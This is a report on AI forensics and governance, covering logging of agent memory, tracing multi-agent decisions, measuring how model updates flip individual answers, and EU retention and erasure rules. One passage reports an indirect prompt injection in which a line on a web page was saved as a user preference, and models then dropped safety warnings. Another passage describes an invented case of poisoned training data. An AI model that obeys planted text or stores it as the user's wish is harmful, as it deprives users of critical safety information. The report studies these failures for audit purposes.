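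An agent with memory needs a history of its notes, because they can change after a decision. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads in its notes that a patient's fast pulse is normal for her, and advises a nurse to wait. Overnight, the software merges that note with others and deletes the detail about her pulse. A copy of the memory saved the next morning would be missing that detail, so the log should keep the complete text that the model received, including the notes.

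*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks this text among the evidence that disappears fastest. Only the contents of the processor's memory disappear sooner. Logs, document stores, agents' notes and weights last longer, and training data lasts longest. Investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first, but much of it exists only if somebody switched on recording before the incident. The developer tends to hold the durable evidence, out of reach of the organisation that first notices the harm.

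*The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids the problem of unpredictable models by storing every response. During a replay, the software looks up the stored response to each request instead of calling the model again, so it can reconstruct what the agent did even if the model would answer differently today. Investigators still need the model to find out what the assistant would have advised without the note, because that request was never made and has no stored response.

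### Decisions spread over several agents

Suppose a hospital uses several AI agents to plan discharges. A coordinating agent asks one agent to summarise a patient's notes, another to fetch her sepsis score and a third to check how many beds are free. The summary leaves out her fever, the score is 41 and the ward is full. The coordinator recommends sending her home. Each agent keeps its own log, but even if every log is accurate, no single log is enough to reconstruct the decision.

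*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies three difficulties in reconstructing a past decision. The decision consists of many smaller ones, the evidence lies in separate logs with no common case number, and it is unclear who answers for the result. Solozobov rates how many of six kinds of evidence different systems produce without extra equipment. Rule-based software produces five, a mixture of rules and machine learning three, machine learning with human review one, and groups of agents none. These ratings are one researcher's reasoned judgement rather than measurements from real investigations. The rating for machine learning excludes systems that learn continuously, which Solozobov says need a case-by-case assessment.

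The proposed remedy is for each agent to record the task it received, the limits it checked, the tasks it passed on and its output. A shared identifier would link the records of the discharge case into a tree, which an investigator could follow down to the summary that omitted the fever. Solozobov warns that a language model may invent plausible reasons after the fact, so the record should rely on what ordinary software can confirm, such as whether a permission check took place. Solozobov estimates that even this would make four of the six kinds of evidence partly available and none fully available.

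These improvements also require every agent's supplier to cooperate. If the summarising agent runs on another company's model, the hospital can record what it sent and received but cannot make the supplier reveal anything else.

### When the supplier has withdrawn the model

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an invented case to show how access limits what an investigator can find out. An assistant at a financial firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's supplier, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm, which has its own logs and documents, can show that a suspicious document does not by itself cause the behaviour, but it cannot look inside the model. A regulator has only transcripts and the name of a model version, which it learns the supplier has already replaced. The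 regulator can describe what happened but cannot find out why.

A hospital that rents a model could end up in the regulator's position. It can save each complete request and answer, and the version name the supplier reports. It can also run a fixed set of test cases every week and keep the answers as some evidence of how the model behaved before the supplier withdrew it. But it still has to trust that the version name was correct. The more reliable solutions are a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions available for investigations, or a model the hospital can download and store, as Cursor can with Kimi K2.5.

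### Which of these records the law requires

The AI Act does not contain a general duty to save past versions of a system. For a high-risk system, its requirements divide roughly as follows:

| Basis in the AI Act | Records |
|---|---|
| Express | Event logs; the version and its relation to earlier ones; a description of the training data and method; signed test reports; relevant changes over the system's life |
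| Inference only | The version behind each output; the time of each update; saved weights, memory and document index for each version; the version of an upstream model; some protection against altered logs |
| None | The order of the training data, random seeds and working state; exact replay; hash chains and outside timestamps; proof of training; preservation of a withdrawn model |

Saved weights are the most important item in the middle row, and the argument for keeping them is reasonable but not conclusive. The engineering guide by aai-institute links the purposes of the Article 12 log to tracing a fault back to the training data and reconstructing how a model came about. A company that has deleted W10 will struggle to do either. But Article 12 refers to recording events, and CEN's draft standard defines traceability as reconstruction from the logs, so a company could argue that its log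 and test reports are enough.

Other laws do not explicitly require companies to keep a copy of every version. The Machinery Regulation requires a record of uploaded versions of safety software, but not copies of them. The repeatability requirement in European device law is hard to meet without the weights, though again this is an inference. The FDA's advice on comparing versions gives the company a reason to keep the original and previous versions, but the company could delete all the versions in between.

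Article 25(4), on the written agreement between provider and supplier, is probably the most useful provision for rented models. It does not require a supplier to keep old models, but the provider can ask for that in the agreement, before the supplier has withdrawn any.

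## Detecting that the system now reads the same case differently

With the saved versions, an engineer can show that the March patient's data produced a score of 41 in March and 57 in June. But nobody will run that check unless something draws attention to her case. To find such changes routinely, the company has to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the outputs for each case, not just the average accuracy.

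### How a better average can hide new errors

Suppose the company keeps the cases of 10,000 past patients, 1,000 of whom had sepsis, and runs two versions of its software on all of them. For each patient, each version either raises an alert or does not.

| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 8,700 | 400 | 9,100 |
| New version wrong | 300 | 600 | 900 |
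| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, which looks like a small and harmless improvement. But the new version corrects 400 errors and makes 300 new ones, so the interpretation has changed for 700 patients. If *N* is the number of cases, *C* the number of corrected errors and *E* the number of new errors, then:

- change in accuracy = (*C* − *E*) / *N* = 1 percentage point
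- flip rate = (*C* + *E*) / *N* = 7%
- rate of new errors = *E* / *N* = 3%

The second formula works only when there are two possible outputs. With three or more, the output for a case can change from one wrong answer to another, so the company has to count every case whose output changed and divide by *N*.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls a corrected error a positive flip and a new error a negative flip. Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in different ways. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases that the old version got right, which gives 300 / 9,000, or 3.3%. A test report should therefore state its denominator.

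The two accuracy figures only loosely constrain the flip rate. When accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, the flip rate can be anywhere from 1%, if the new version makes no new errors, to 19%, if it corrects all 1,000 old errors and makes 900 new ones.

The problem can also go unnoticed under limits on sensitivity and false alerts. Suppose 60 of the 300 new errors are missed sepsis cases and 50 of the corrections are newly caught ones. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 79%, and false alerts fall from 8.9% to 7.7% of patients without sepsis. Both figures stay well within the limits in the company's draft plan, which requires sensitivity of at least 75% and allows false alerts for up to 10% of patients without sepsis. Yet 60 patients with sepsis whom the old version would have caught no longer trigger an alert.

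The flip rate doesn't measure how much a score changes. With an alert threshold of 50, a score that moves from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while one that moves from 5 to 45 does not. The company should also record the change in each score.

### How often new versions change individual answers

Companies that rent a language model have to move to a new version when the supplier retires the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what such moves do to individual answers. They put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its share of right answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. Four of their nine comparisons show the pattern:

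| Update and type of question | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contained reliable changes in both directions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose by 2.3 points on the knowledge questions but fell by 3.2 points on the 57 medical questions. The team chose tests on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong, so reliable changes are probably less common on everyday questions.

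Some of the losses depended on how strictly the team compared answers. The 3.9-point drop in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored differences in formatting. A doctor reading the replies might not have noticed the change in formatting, but software that extracts a number from each reply could have failed.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found more change between versions of small open models, using ten answers to each of 2,000 questions. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, while results changed reliably on 21% of the questions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, and results changed on 28%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce just as many.

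In both experiments, asking each question once was a poor way to detect these changes. In the Llama comparison, this method missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. When Xu and Wu drew one answer at random from each version, only 87 of the 202 reliable losses appeared as a right answer turning wrong.

A language model can give different answers to the same case without any update. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, four models recommended treatment for the same 107 cancer cases several times. On average, later answers differed from the first in 13% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4o. For such a system, a 7% flip rate after an update would not be evidence of a change. But each saved version of the sepsis model gives the same patient the same score every time, so all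 700 flips come from the update.

Small clinical comparisons are hard to interpret. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some changes moved towards the clinical guideline and others moved away from it. With so few scenarios, nobody can tell how many of these changes came from new versions.

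A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also reports that a model's moral judgments drifted under an unchanged identifier, but could not establish what had changed on the supplier's side. It suggests measuring drift against how often a model ordinarily gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated. For Claude models given identical prompts two to four weeks apart, that agreement was 97.5% to 98.8%. A hospital that rents a model therefore has another reason to rerun its fixed test cases every week.

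### Changes that come from stored memory

Testing a system with an empty memory cannot detect changes caused by what it has stored about its users. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) measured such changes in 100 everyday scenarios, many of them about health, money or safety. The question and the relevant facts stayed the same while only the stored notes about the user varied. Two other language models graded the answers, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

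One added note, that the user prefers short, simple answers, made every model leave out more:

| Model | Answers missing a critical item, without the note | With the note | Answers that chose for the user, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

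The last column covers 20 scenarios in which the best option depends on the user's own priorities, such as the choice between two kinds of life insurance. Without the note, the models picked an option and left the trade-off unexplained in at most 3% of answers. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that omitted a critical item gave no sign that anything was missing.

A model can save a preference that the user never stated. In another test, the models summarised a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek saved it every time as the user's wish for short answers without warnings, and 93% of Gemini's later answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical item. When asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini suggested an eave or awning and left out the warning about carbon monoxide.

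The exact percentages are uncertain because the two grading models agreed on only 82% of the items and only one person reviewed the AI-written scenarios. But a rise from 16% to 64% is too large to attribute to the grading. A company whose assistant stores notes should run each test case with several typical memories, including an empty one, and count flips between memories as well as between versions.

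### A procedure with fixed reference cases

For the sepsis software, a workable procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose the cases.** The set should cover every patient group and include many borderline patients, because cases that every version finds easy reveal little. Under both Llama versions, Cacioli found that 52% of the questions were always right or always wrong. The company saves the exact inputs, calculates a fingerprint of the whole set and keeps it from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to it.
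2. **Measure ordinary variation.** The company runs the old version on the set several times. The sepsis model should produce no flips, but a language model will produce some.
3. **Run each new version.** For gated updates, this happens before release. If updates go live unattended, the company can run the set every night on a copy of the current state.
4. **Count flips by group and direction.** Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 patients are over 75, and 180 of the 300 new errors fall among them. Their rate of new errors is 9%, compared with 1.5% for everyone else.
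5. **Ask experts about a sample.** Doctors see the patient's data and both outputs, without knowing which version produced which. This matters most where the recorded diagnosis is doubtful. If they judge 40 of 100 randomly chosen flips to be for the worse, the true number among all 700 is probably between 210 and 350.
6. **Act on thresholds set in advance.** The numbers below are illustrative.

| Result on the reference cases | Response |
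|---|---|
| At most 5% of cases have flipped since the hospital's last notice | Record the figures |
| More than 5% have flipped, or more than 8% in any patient group | Notify the hospital, naming the groups and the direction |
| More than 5% of the sepsis cases caught before are now missed | Hold the release until doctors have reviewed them |
| A version already in use falls below the limits in the company's plan | Return to the previous version |

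In the example, the 7% flip rate would trigger a notice. The 60 newly missed patients are 7.5% of the 800 whom the old version caught, so the release would also have to wait for the doctors.

The company should compare each version both with last week's and with the last version it told the hospital about, because weekly comparisons alone cannot show how many cases the system now reads differently from that earlier version. If 3% of cases flip every week, the difference after three months may still be close to 3% because the same borderline patients keep moving back and forth, or it may be far higher because different patients flip each time.

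*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a similar check for researchers who use language models to label texts. They freeze and fingerprint a set of texts, then measure how well the model agrees with people, corrected for chance. In the paper's example, agreement falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which passes, and then to 0.53 after a change in numerical precision, which triggers a warning. The check is useful, but agreement is another average, so flips in opposite directions cancel out.

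A reliable warning sign would let the company detect new errors on live patients without a set of known answers. Sheng and Lu tested possible signs on open models, including the new version's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved. No sign worked best for every task and update. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence identified new errors quite well among questions the old version was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, it did little better than guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which produced a clear gain in only one of the three cases they discuss. The company can still run both versions on live patients and count the cases where their answers differ, but it has to wait for diagnoses to learn which version was right.

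### Three causes of a changed result

Results can change because the world, the system or the accepted meaning of a category has changed. Besides data drift, engineers recognize concept drift, a shift in the relation between inputs and the desired output. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists these and other causes, such as new versions from a supplier and changes in the documents that a system searches. The most useful test is to run the old inputs through the current version.

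| What changed | Sepsis example | Old inputs on the current version | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A new laboratory analyser gives higher readings | Same output | Logged inputs, which shift on a particular date |
| The system | The weekly retraining | Different output | Log entries for updates, and the saved versions |
| The meaning of "sepsis" | Doctors adopt a new definition | Same output, which may now count as wrong | An answer key with the date and definition behind each answer |

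*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends separating local changes, such as new analysers or reference ranges, from a vendor's model updates, since they may need different monitoring and testing. The remedies also differ, because reverting to an older version of the software would not fix a faulty analyser.

The March patient's stored inputs give different scores on the two versions, so the system has changed. Retraining may have raised her score if the hospital adopted a broader definition of sepsis in April, because its records from then on would label more patients like her as having sepsis. An engineer could check this by retraining a copy on the same records, labeled under the old definition. If the copy gives her about 41, the change in definition explains most of the rise.

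### When the reference cases go out of date

A new definition can also make results on the reference set misleading. Suppose it changes the correct answer for 200 of the 10,000 cases, and the old version had been right about 180 of them. Under the new answers it is right about only the other 20, so its accuracy falls by 1.6 points although its outputs haven't changed. If the company then retrains the software to apply the new definition but forgets to update the answer key, those 180 cases will look like new errors, and the company might restore the old version by mistake.

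A change in the law can have the same effect. If a court ruled that employers must count part-time work as full experience, some applicants whom a recruitment system had correctly ranked low under the old rule would now deserve a higher rank. In content moderation, a policy change gives 10,000 of the 50,000 test posts in *Case as Judge* (2026) a new label. The moderation system in the paper looks up similar cases in a library that staff can edit, so its decisions can follow the new policy while its models stay fixed. Explaining such a change would require a saved copy of the library, not just of the models.

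*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows how to keep an answer key current. The benchmark tests language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. For each answer, Epstein recorded the source, the date of access, the sentence that supports it and the date from which the rule applies. A program regularly fetches each source again and checks that the sentence is still there. Even so, one answer, on acute rheumatic fever, was out of date. Epstein corrected it in October 2026 and rescored the stored replies without running the models again.

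The sepsis company could do the same if it keeps every version's outputs on the reference cases. It should also number the editions of the answer key and avoid comparing scores across them, as Epstein does when the scoring of a question changes. The cases also become outdated as treatments and laboratory tests change. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core of cases for comparing versions and add a batch of recent ones every quarter.

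Language models may keep applying an old rule after it has been revised. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested this with revised clinical guidelines. In one condition, the models received an earlier recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and in another they had to rely on what they had already learned. Supplying the current rule can help a great deal. In Epstein's tests of 28 models, giving the model the relevant clause eliminated 86% of the failures. The log should therefore record which edition of the rule the system received.

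### Telling users about changes that matter

A company may detect all these changes and still leave the nurses unaware of them. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for this problem. Familiar methods of explaining AI mostly explain one output from one version, so they do not help much here.

Hatherley suggests three remedies. Bi-factual explanations would explain the old and new outputs together. Dynamic model reporting would keep documentation current throughout the system's life. Update compatibility would restrict updates so that behaviour stays the same where users depend on it. There is some evidence that the third is feasible, as Cacioli cites a 2024 method by Echterhoff and colleagues that reduced negative flips in language models by up to 40%. But making a model more compatible with its predecessor may preserve some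 of its predecessor's errors.

In June 2026, Ferrario and Hatherley proposed a rule for deciding which updates to disclose. It builds on the measurements and levels they use to decide when a changed system needs attention. They call the list of measurements a profile. For updates that leave the system on the same level, the provider calculates how far the profile has moved since deployment:

disclose the update if Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*)) > ε

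Here *m*(*t*₀) is the list of measurements at deployment, *m*(*t*) the current list, Δ the distance between them, and ε a threshold that depends on the setting. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

One constructed example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. New scanner firmware alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, the system fails to recommend transfer for a patient who needs it, and the doctor on duty does not know that its behaviour has changed. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change.

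Under the proposal, a short on-screen banner would say that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and link to a comparison. Managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record. The provider would also keep evidence that the hospital had received and acknowledged the notice.

The proposal can be tested on the sepsis software. Suppose its profile contains sensitivity, the rate of false alerts and sensitivity among patients over 75, and the company sets ε at 0.05:

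| Measurement | At deployment | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| False alerts | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| Sensitivity, over 75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | 0.042 |

The total is below the threshold, so the nurses get no notice, although the software now treats 7% of patients differently. If the profile contains only averages, the rule can miss changes in how the software treats individual patients. Adding the flip rate since deployment raises the total to 0.112 and triggers a notice. This addition fits Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal, which leaves the choice of measurements open and mentions shifts in behaviour among the things worth disclosing.

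Frequent retraining can also produce too many notices. The rule compares each new version with the one first deployed, so once the system has changed enough, most later versions will stay above the threshold. The hospital could then get a notice every week, and the nurses would soon ignore them. The company could instead measure from the last version it disclosed. Small changes would still add up until they crossed the threshold, and each notice would describe something new.

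Nurses might learn from a notice in May that patients with a mild fever and a fast pulse now trigger alerts more often, which would help them interpret a score like 57. An investigator could not learn from it why the March patient's score rose, and a click on a banner is weak evidence that a tired nurse understood the notice. The company also chooses the measurements and the threshold, so it has some freedom to avoid unwelcome notices. Ferrario and Hatherley reply that a provider who stays silent bears documented responsibility for that decision, which reviewers can examine later.

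Nobody appears to have tried the proposal in a hospital. Ferrario and Hatherley leave choosing thresholds and testing different kinds of notice to future work.

### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must keep collecting and analysing information about performance and risks in real use, partly to check that the systems still comply. The amended Article 72(3), in the text from the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the technical documentation.

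The paragraph does not mention reference cases or flip rates, so a company could argue that quarterly figures for sensitivity and false alerts are enough. The better argument is that a company must know which patients each update affects to assess whether a learning system still complies, but the wording does not settle this. The Commission's guidance, due by 2 September 2027, must include a template for the plan, which could include fields for flips by patient group and the date of the answer key. Because the template will be guidance, a company could still justify another method.

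If an update changes how the software reads some cases but stays within the permitted limits, the Act does not seem to require the company to tell anyone directly. The hospital learns from the instructions for use that the software will be retrained, and an authority that asks for the technical documentation can find the changes the company considered relevant. Neither gets a notice when the updated software reads 7% of the cases differently, and no provision appears to give nurses or patients one. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly find that the Act identifies which changes matter for compliance but not how to make permitted changes understandable to users.

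If flips, meaning cases the system now reads differently, show that an update has gone beyond the plan, the update may be a substantial modification. The provider must report a serious incident if a changed interpretation contributed to it. In other cases, a hospital that wants to be told about flips has to require this in the contract, which could specify the reference cases, the flip rate that triggers a notice, and who at the hospital receives it.

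## Deciding how long to keep records and what to delete

Comparing two versions' outputs on the same case requires records from when the older version was in use. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's documentation to be kept for at least ten years, but its event logs for a minimum of only six months. The documentation for the sepsis software can therefore still exist more than nine years after the logs for any one patient have been deleted.

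### The periods in the AI Act

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, the periods are as follows:

| Record | Who keeps it | Period | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality system documentation, declaration of conformity, notified body decisions | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | 18 |
| Technical documentation, declaration, any certificate | EU representative of a provider from outside the EU | The same 10 years | 22(3) |
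| Instructions for use, declaration, any certificate | Importer | The same 10 years | 23(5) |
| Event logs under its control | Provider | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months | 19 |
| Event logs under its control | Deployer | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months | 26(6) |

The Act lets other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, change how long logs must be kept. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the files that financial services law requires.

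Who controls a log depends largely on where the software runs. If it runs on the hospital's server, the hospital probably controls the scores, while the company has its own record of the weekly updates. If the hospital keeps its entries for three years but the company deletes its entries after six months, the hospital can still prove what score a patient got, but it may be unable to find out how the software version that produced it came about. Their contract should require both to keep their records for the same length of time.

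### Medical devices and recruitment

EU medical device law sets a similar period, but it starts later. Under Article 10(8) of the Medical Devices Regulation, a manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 years for implants, after it places the last device covered by the declaration of conformity on the market.

In the United States, ISO 13485, which the FDA's rules incorporate, requires makers to keep quality records for the lifetime of the device, as the maker defines it, and for no less than two years after release. "Lifetime" is hard to apply to software that changes every week. If the company treated each version as a device with a one-week lifetime, it could delete that version's records after two years. It makes more sense to define the lifetime as lasting until the last hospital stops using the product.

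Neither set of device rules requires an entry for every score. But national law requires hospitals to keep patient records, in Germany generally for ten years after treatment ends. If the software writes its score and version number into the patient's record, the hospital will keep both for as long as it keeps the record.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after making the record or taking the employment decision, whichever is later. The term covers the system's inputs and outputs, and the data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. A retailer in California that retrains its ranking system on the last twelve months of applications would have to keep that training set for four years. It is less clear whether the retrained weights also count as data under the rule. The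 AI Act does not expressly require a retailer in Spain to keep the training set for that long.

### When the ten years begin

Suppose the company first sells its software on 1 September 2028 and a fifth hospital buys a copy in September 2032. In September 2036 the company releases another weekly version. How long must it keep the test report for that version?

| Start of the ten years | When the company may delete the report | Argument |
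|---|---|---|
| First sale of the product | September 2038 | Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" |
| Sale of each copy | September 2038 for the first four hospitals, September 2042 for the fifth | EU product law usually looks at each item separately |
| Release of each version | September 2046 | Every version gets the full ten years |

Counting from each release is the hardest option to defend legally, because it would treat every Monday's weights as a new system, which the exemption for pre-determined changes is meant to prevent. But counting from the first sale would, oddly, let the company delete the report on a version from August 2038 within weeks. A substantial modification would presumably start a new period, since it requires a new assessment.

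The sepsis software is a medical device, so it also has to meet the device rule, whose retention period starts at the last sale. This helps, but a hospital may keep using a copy, with weekly updates, for many years after that. The company would be safest keeping the whole file until ten years after the last hospital stops using the software.

Article 18 is also unclear about whether a provider has to keep old versions of its documentation. A provider that overwrites the file at every update would have an accurate description of the current system in 2038, but perhaps only a short list of changes to show what the system was like in 2028. Keeping every version avoids this problem and costs almost nothing.

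A small software company may close before the ten-year retention period ends. Each member state must decide how the documentation stays available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes, but this rule does not mention saved versions of the system. A hospital that depends on those versions could ask for copies or have an independent custodian hold them.

### Whether saved weights are documentation or logs

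Under the Act's wording, saved weights are probably neither logs nor technical documentation, since a log records events and Annex IV requires only descriptions and test reports. The company could therefore delete last week's weights on Monday afternoon without breaching the express terms of Article 18 or 19.

There is a reasonable argument for treating saved versions of the system as documentation. A test report might state that version W39 caught 81 of 100 sepsis cases. Without W39, an authority cannot check the report or test the version on other patients. The company can link the two by naming each saved version and its fingerprint in the documentation, then keeping both for the same period. This would be sensible, but no authority seems to have confirmed that it is a duty.

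### A wrong score discovered two years later

The following invented case starts two months after the high-risk duties begin to apply to AI in medical devices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2028 | Version W39 goes live at the first hospital |
| 1 October 2028 | A man with an infected leg wound gets a score of 38, which triggers no alert, and a doctor sends him home |
| 2 October 2028 | W40 replaces W39 |
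| April 2029 | The company and the hospital, which both judged six months suitable, delete the log entries |
| October 2030 | A specialist looking into the man's failing kidneys reads the old notes and suspects that he had sepsis |

The hospital still has his vital signs and blood tests. The company still has the technical documentation, including the retraining procedure and probably the test report for W39. Its release calendar shows that W39 should have been running that day.

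But nobody can show that the patient got a score of 38 or that no alert went out unless the software copied its result into his record. Nobody can show which values the software used either, or whether the server had switched to W39. If the company also deleted the weights, nobody can investigate his score any further.

Saved weights without the log can even mislead. Suppose the company kept W39, and an engineer runs it on the values in the patient's record, one of which the laboratory corrected on 3 October. The result is 52, which suggests that the software raised an alert and the staff ignored it. The hospital may then be blamed when it was the software that missed the patient.

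An authority could object that six months was never a suitable period for this system. The rule on irreversible harm in CEN's draft logging standard supports that objection, but "until someone can identify the harm" is hard to turn into a deletion date.

Adaptive systems can get worse slowly, which is another reason to keep their records longer. With six months of logs, the company has scores from only the latest 26 versions at each hospital. It could notice a sudden drop in quality, but it could not trace a two-year decline to individual patients.

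### What data protection law requires

The company cannot simply keep everything for ten years. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, a principle called storage limitation. It protects health data more strictly than most other data. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force with a few exceptions, such as the one for bias correction.

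A legal duty to keep a record can justify keeping it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, has explained this for another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform may process personal data to meet its duty to protect minors if it can demonstrate that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It should not permanently store a user's age on the basis of that duty alone. The EDPB (2026) also confirms that neither the DSA nor the GDPR outranks the other.

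By the same reasoning, the company could keep the values behind a score in the sepsis log, but not a copy of the patient's whole file. The duty to keep logs for six months firmly justifies keeping them for that period. For longer periods, the company relies on the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" and should write down why it needs the extra time. The GDPR also requires a specific ground for using health data. One such ground is the public interest in safe medical devices, but it applies only where a law provides for the use and for suitable safeguards.

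### When a patient asks for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when an organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions include data the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation, protect public health or deal with legal claims.

Suppose the man with the leg wound asks the hospital and the company in December 2028 to erase his data. His log entry is two months old, so both can refuse to delete it. If they had chosen to keep entries for five years and he asked in December 2029, whether they could refuse would depend on how well they had justified that period. They could also argue that they need the entry for possible legal claims, but any patient might sue one day, and accepting that argument for everyone would leave little of the right to erasure. The argument is much stronger if there has been a complaint or the company knows that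 W39 was faulty.

If the hospital grants the patient's request to delete his data, it destroys evidence he will need in October 2030. The GDPR offers an alternative called restriction, where an organisation keeps the data but mostly stops using them. A person can ask for this when the organisation no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim. A hospital could explain this option before deleting anything, although a patient who doesn't yet know about the harm has little reason to choose it.

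Pseudonymisation reduces the conflict. The hospital replaces each name with a code and keeps the list that connects the two. Europrivacy, reproducing an EDPB announcement, explains that this can help organisations meet their duties on data protection by design and security. The log remains personal data for the hospital because it has the list. Whether the log is personal data for the company depends on whether the company could reasonably identify someone, as the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. An exact arrival time and a rare blood result might be enough to identify a patient.

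Anonymisation would take the data outside the GDPR, but then nobody could find the man's score. It suits the reference cases the company uses to compare versions better than the log. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) have gone out for public comment, so more detailed advice may follow.

Erasing patient data can also break the chain of fingerprints that protects a log against tampering, because a legitimate deletion looks the same as an attempt to hide an entry. The company can avoid this by storing the data outside the chain and putting only its fingerprint in the log entry. It should add a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise someone could work out the data by trying every plausible blood value until one matched. When the company erases the data, it deletes the random number too, and the chain stays intact.

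### Data that have already shaped the weights

Deleting a patient's record does not remove what a model learned from it. For a very simple model, this would be easy to correct. If the model is just the average of 1,000 patients' values, say 50, and the patient who wants their data erased had a value of 90, the new average is (50,000 − 90) / 999, or about 49.96. In a neural network, each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so one patient's influence mixes with everybody else's and the company cannot remove it by simple subtraction.

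Whether the weights are personal data depends on the model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB treated a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's training data from it is insignificant. A small sepsis model that condenses hundreds of thousands of cases into a few thousand weights would probably count as anonymous. Some other designs would not, such as a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each new patient with stored records of earlier ones, or a language model, which can memorise whole passages of text.

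Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain it without that data. This is quick for a small hospital model, so the sepsis company could leave a patient out of the following Monday's version. For larger models, *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into parts and training a separate small model on each. With ten parts, erasing one patient means retraining only one of the ten models. Abdullah X's replay system can also repeat training from a saved point without the erased examples.

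Large language models cost too much to retrain for every deletion request, so developers have looked for ways to adjust the finished weights instead. These methods may hide information without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities still had, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the team stored the weights with only four bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Newer methods may do better, but a company that uses one should test the model in every format it will run in.

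Unlearning also creates a new version of the system. The company has to log that version, run the usual tests and make sure its plan for pre-determined changes covers it. If mostly younger patients ask for erasure, the new version may work less well for younger patients.

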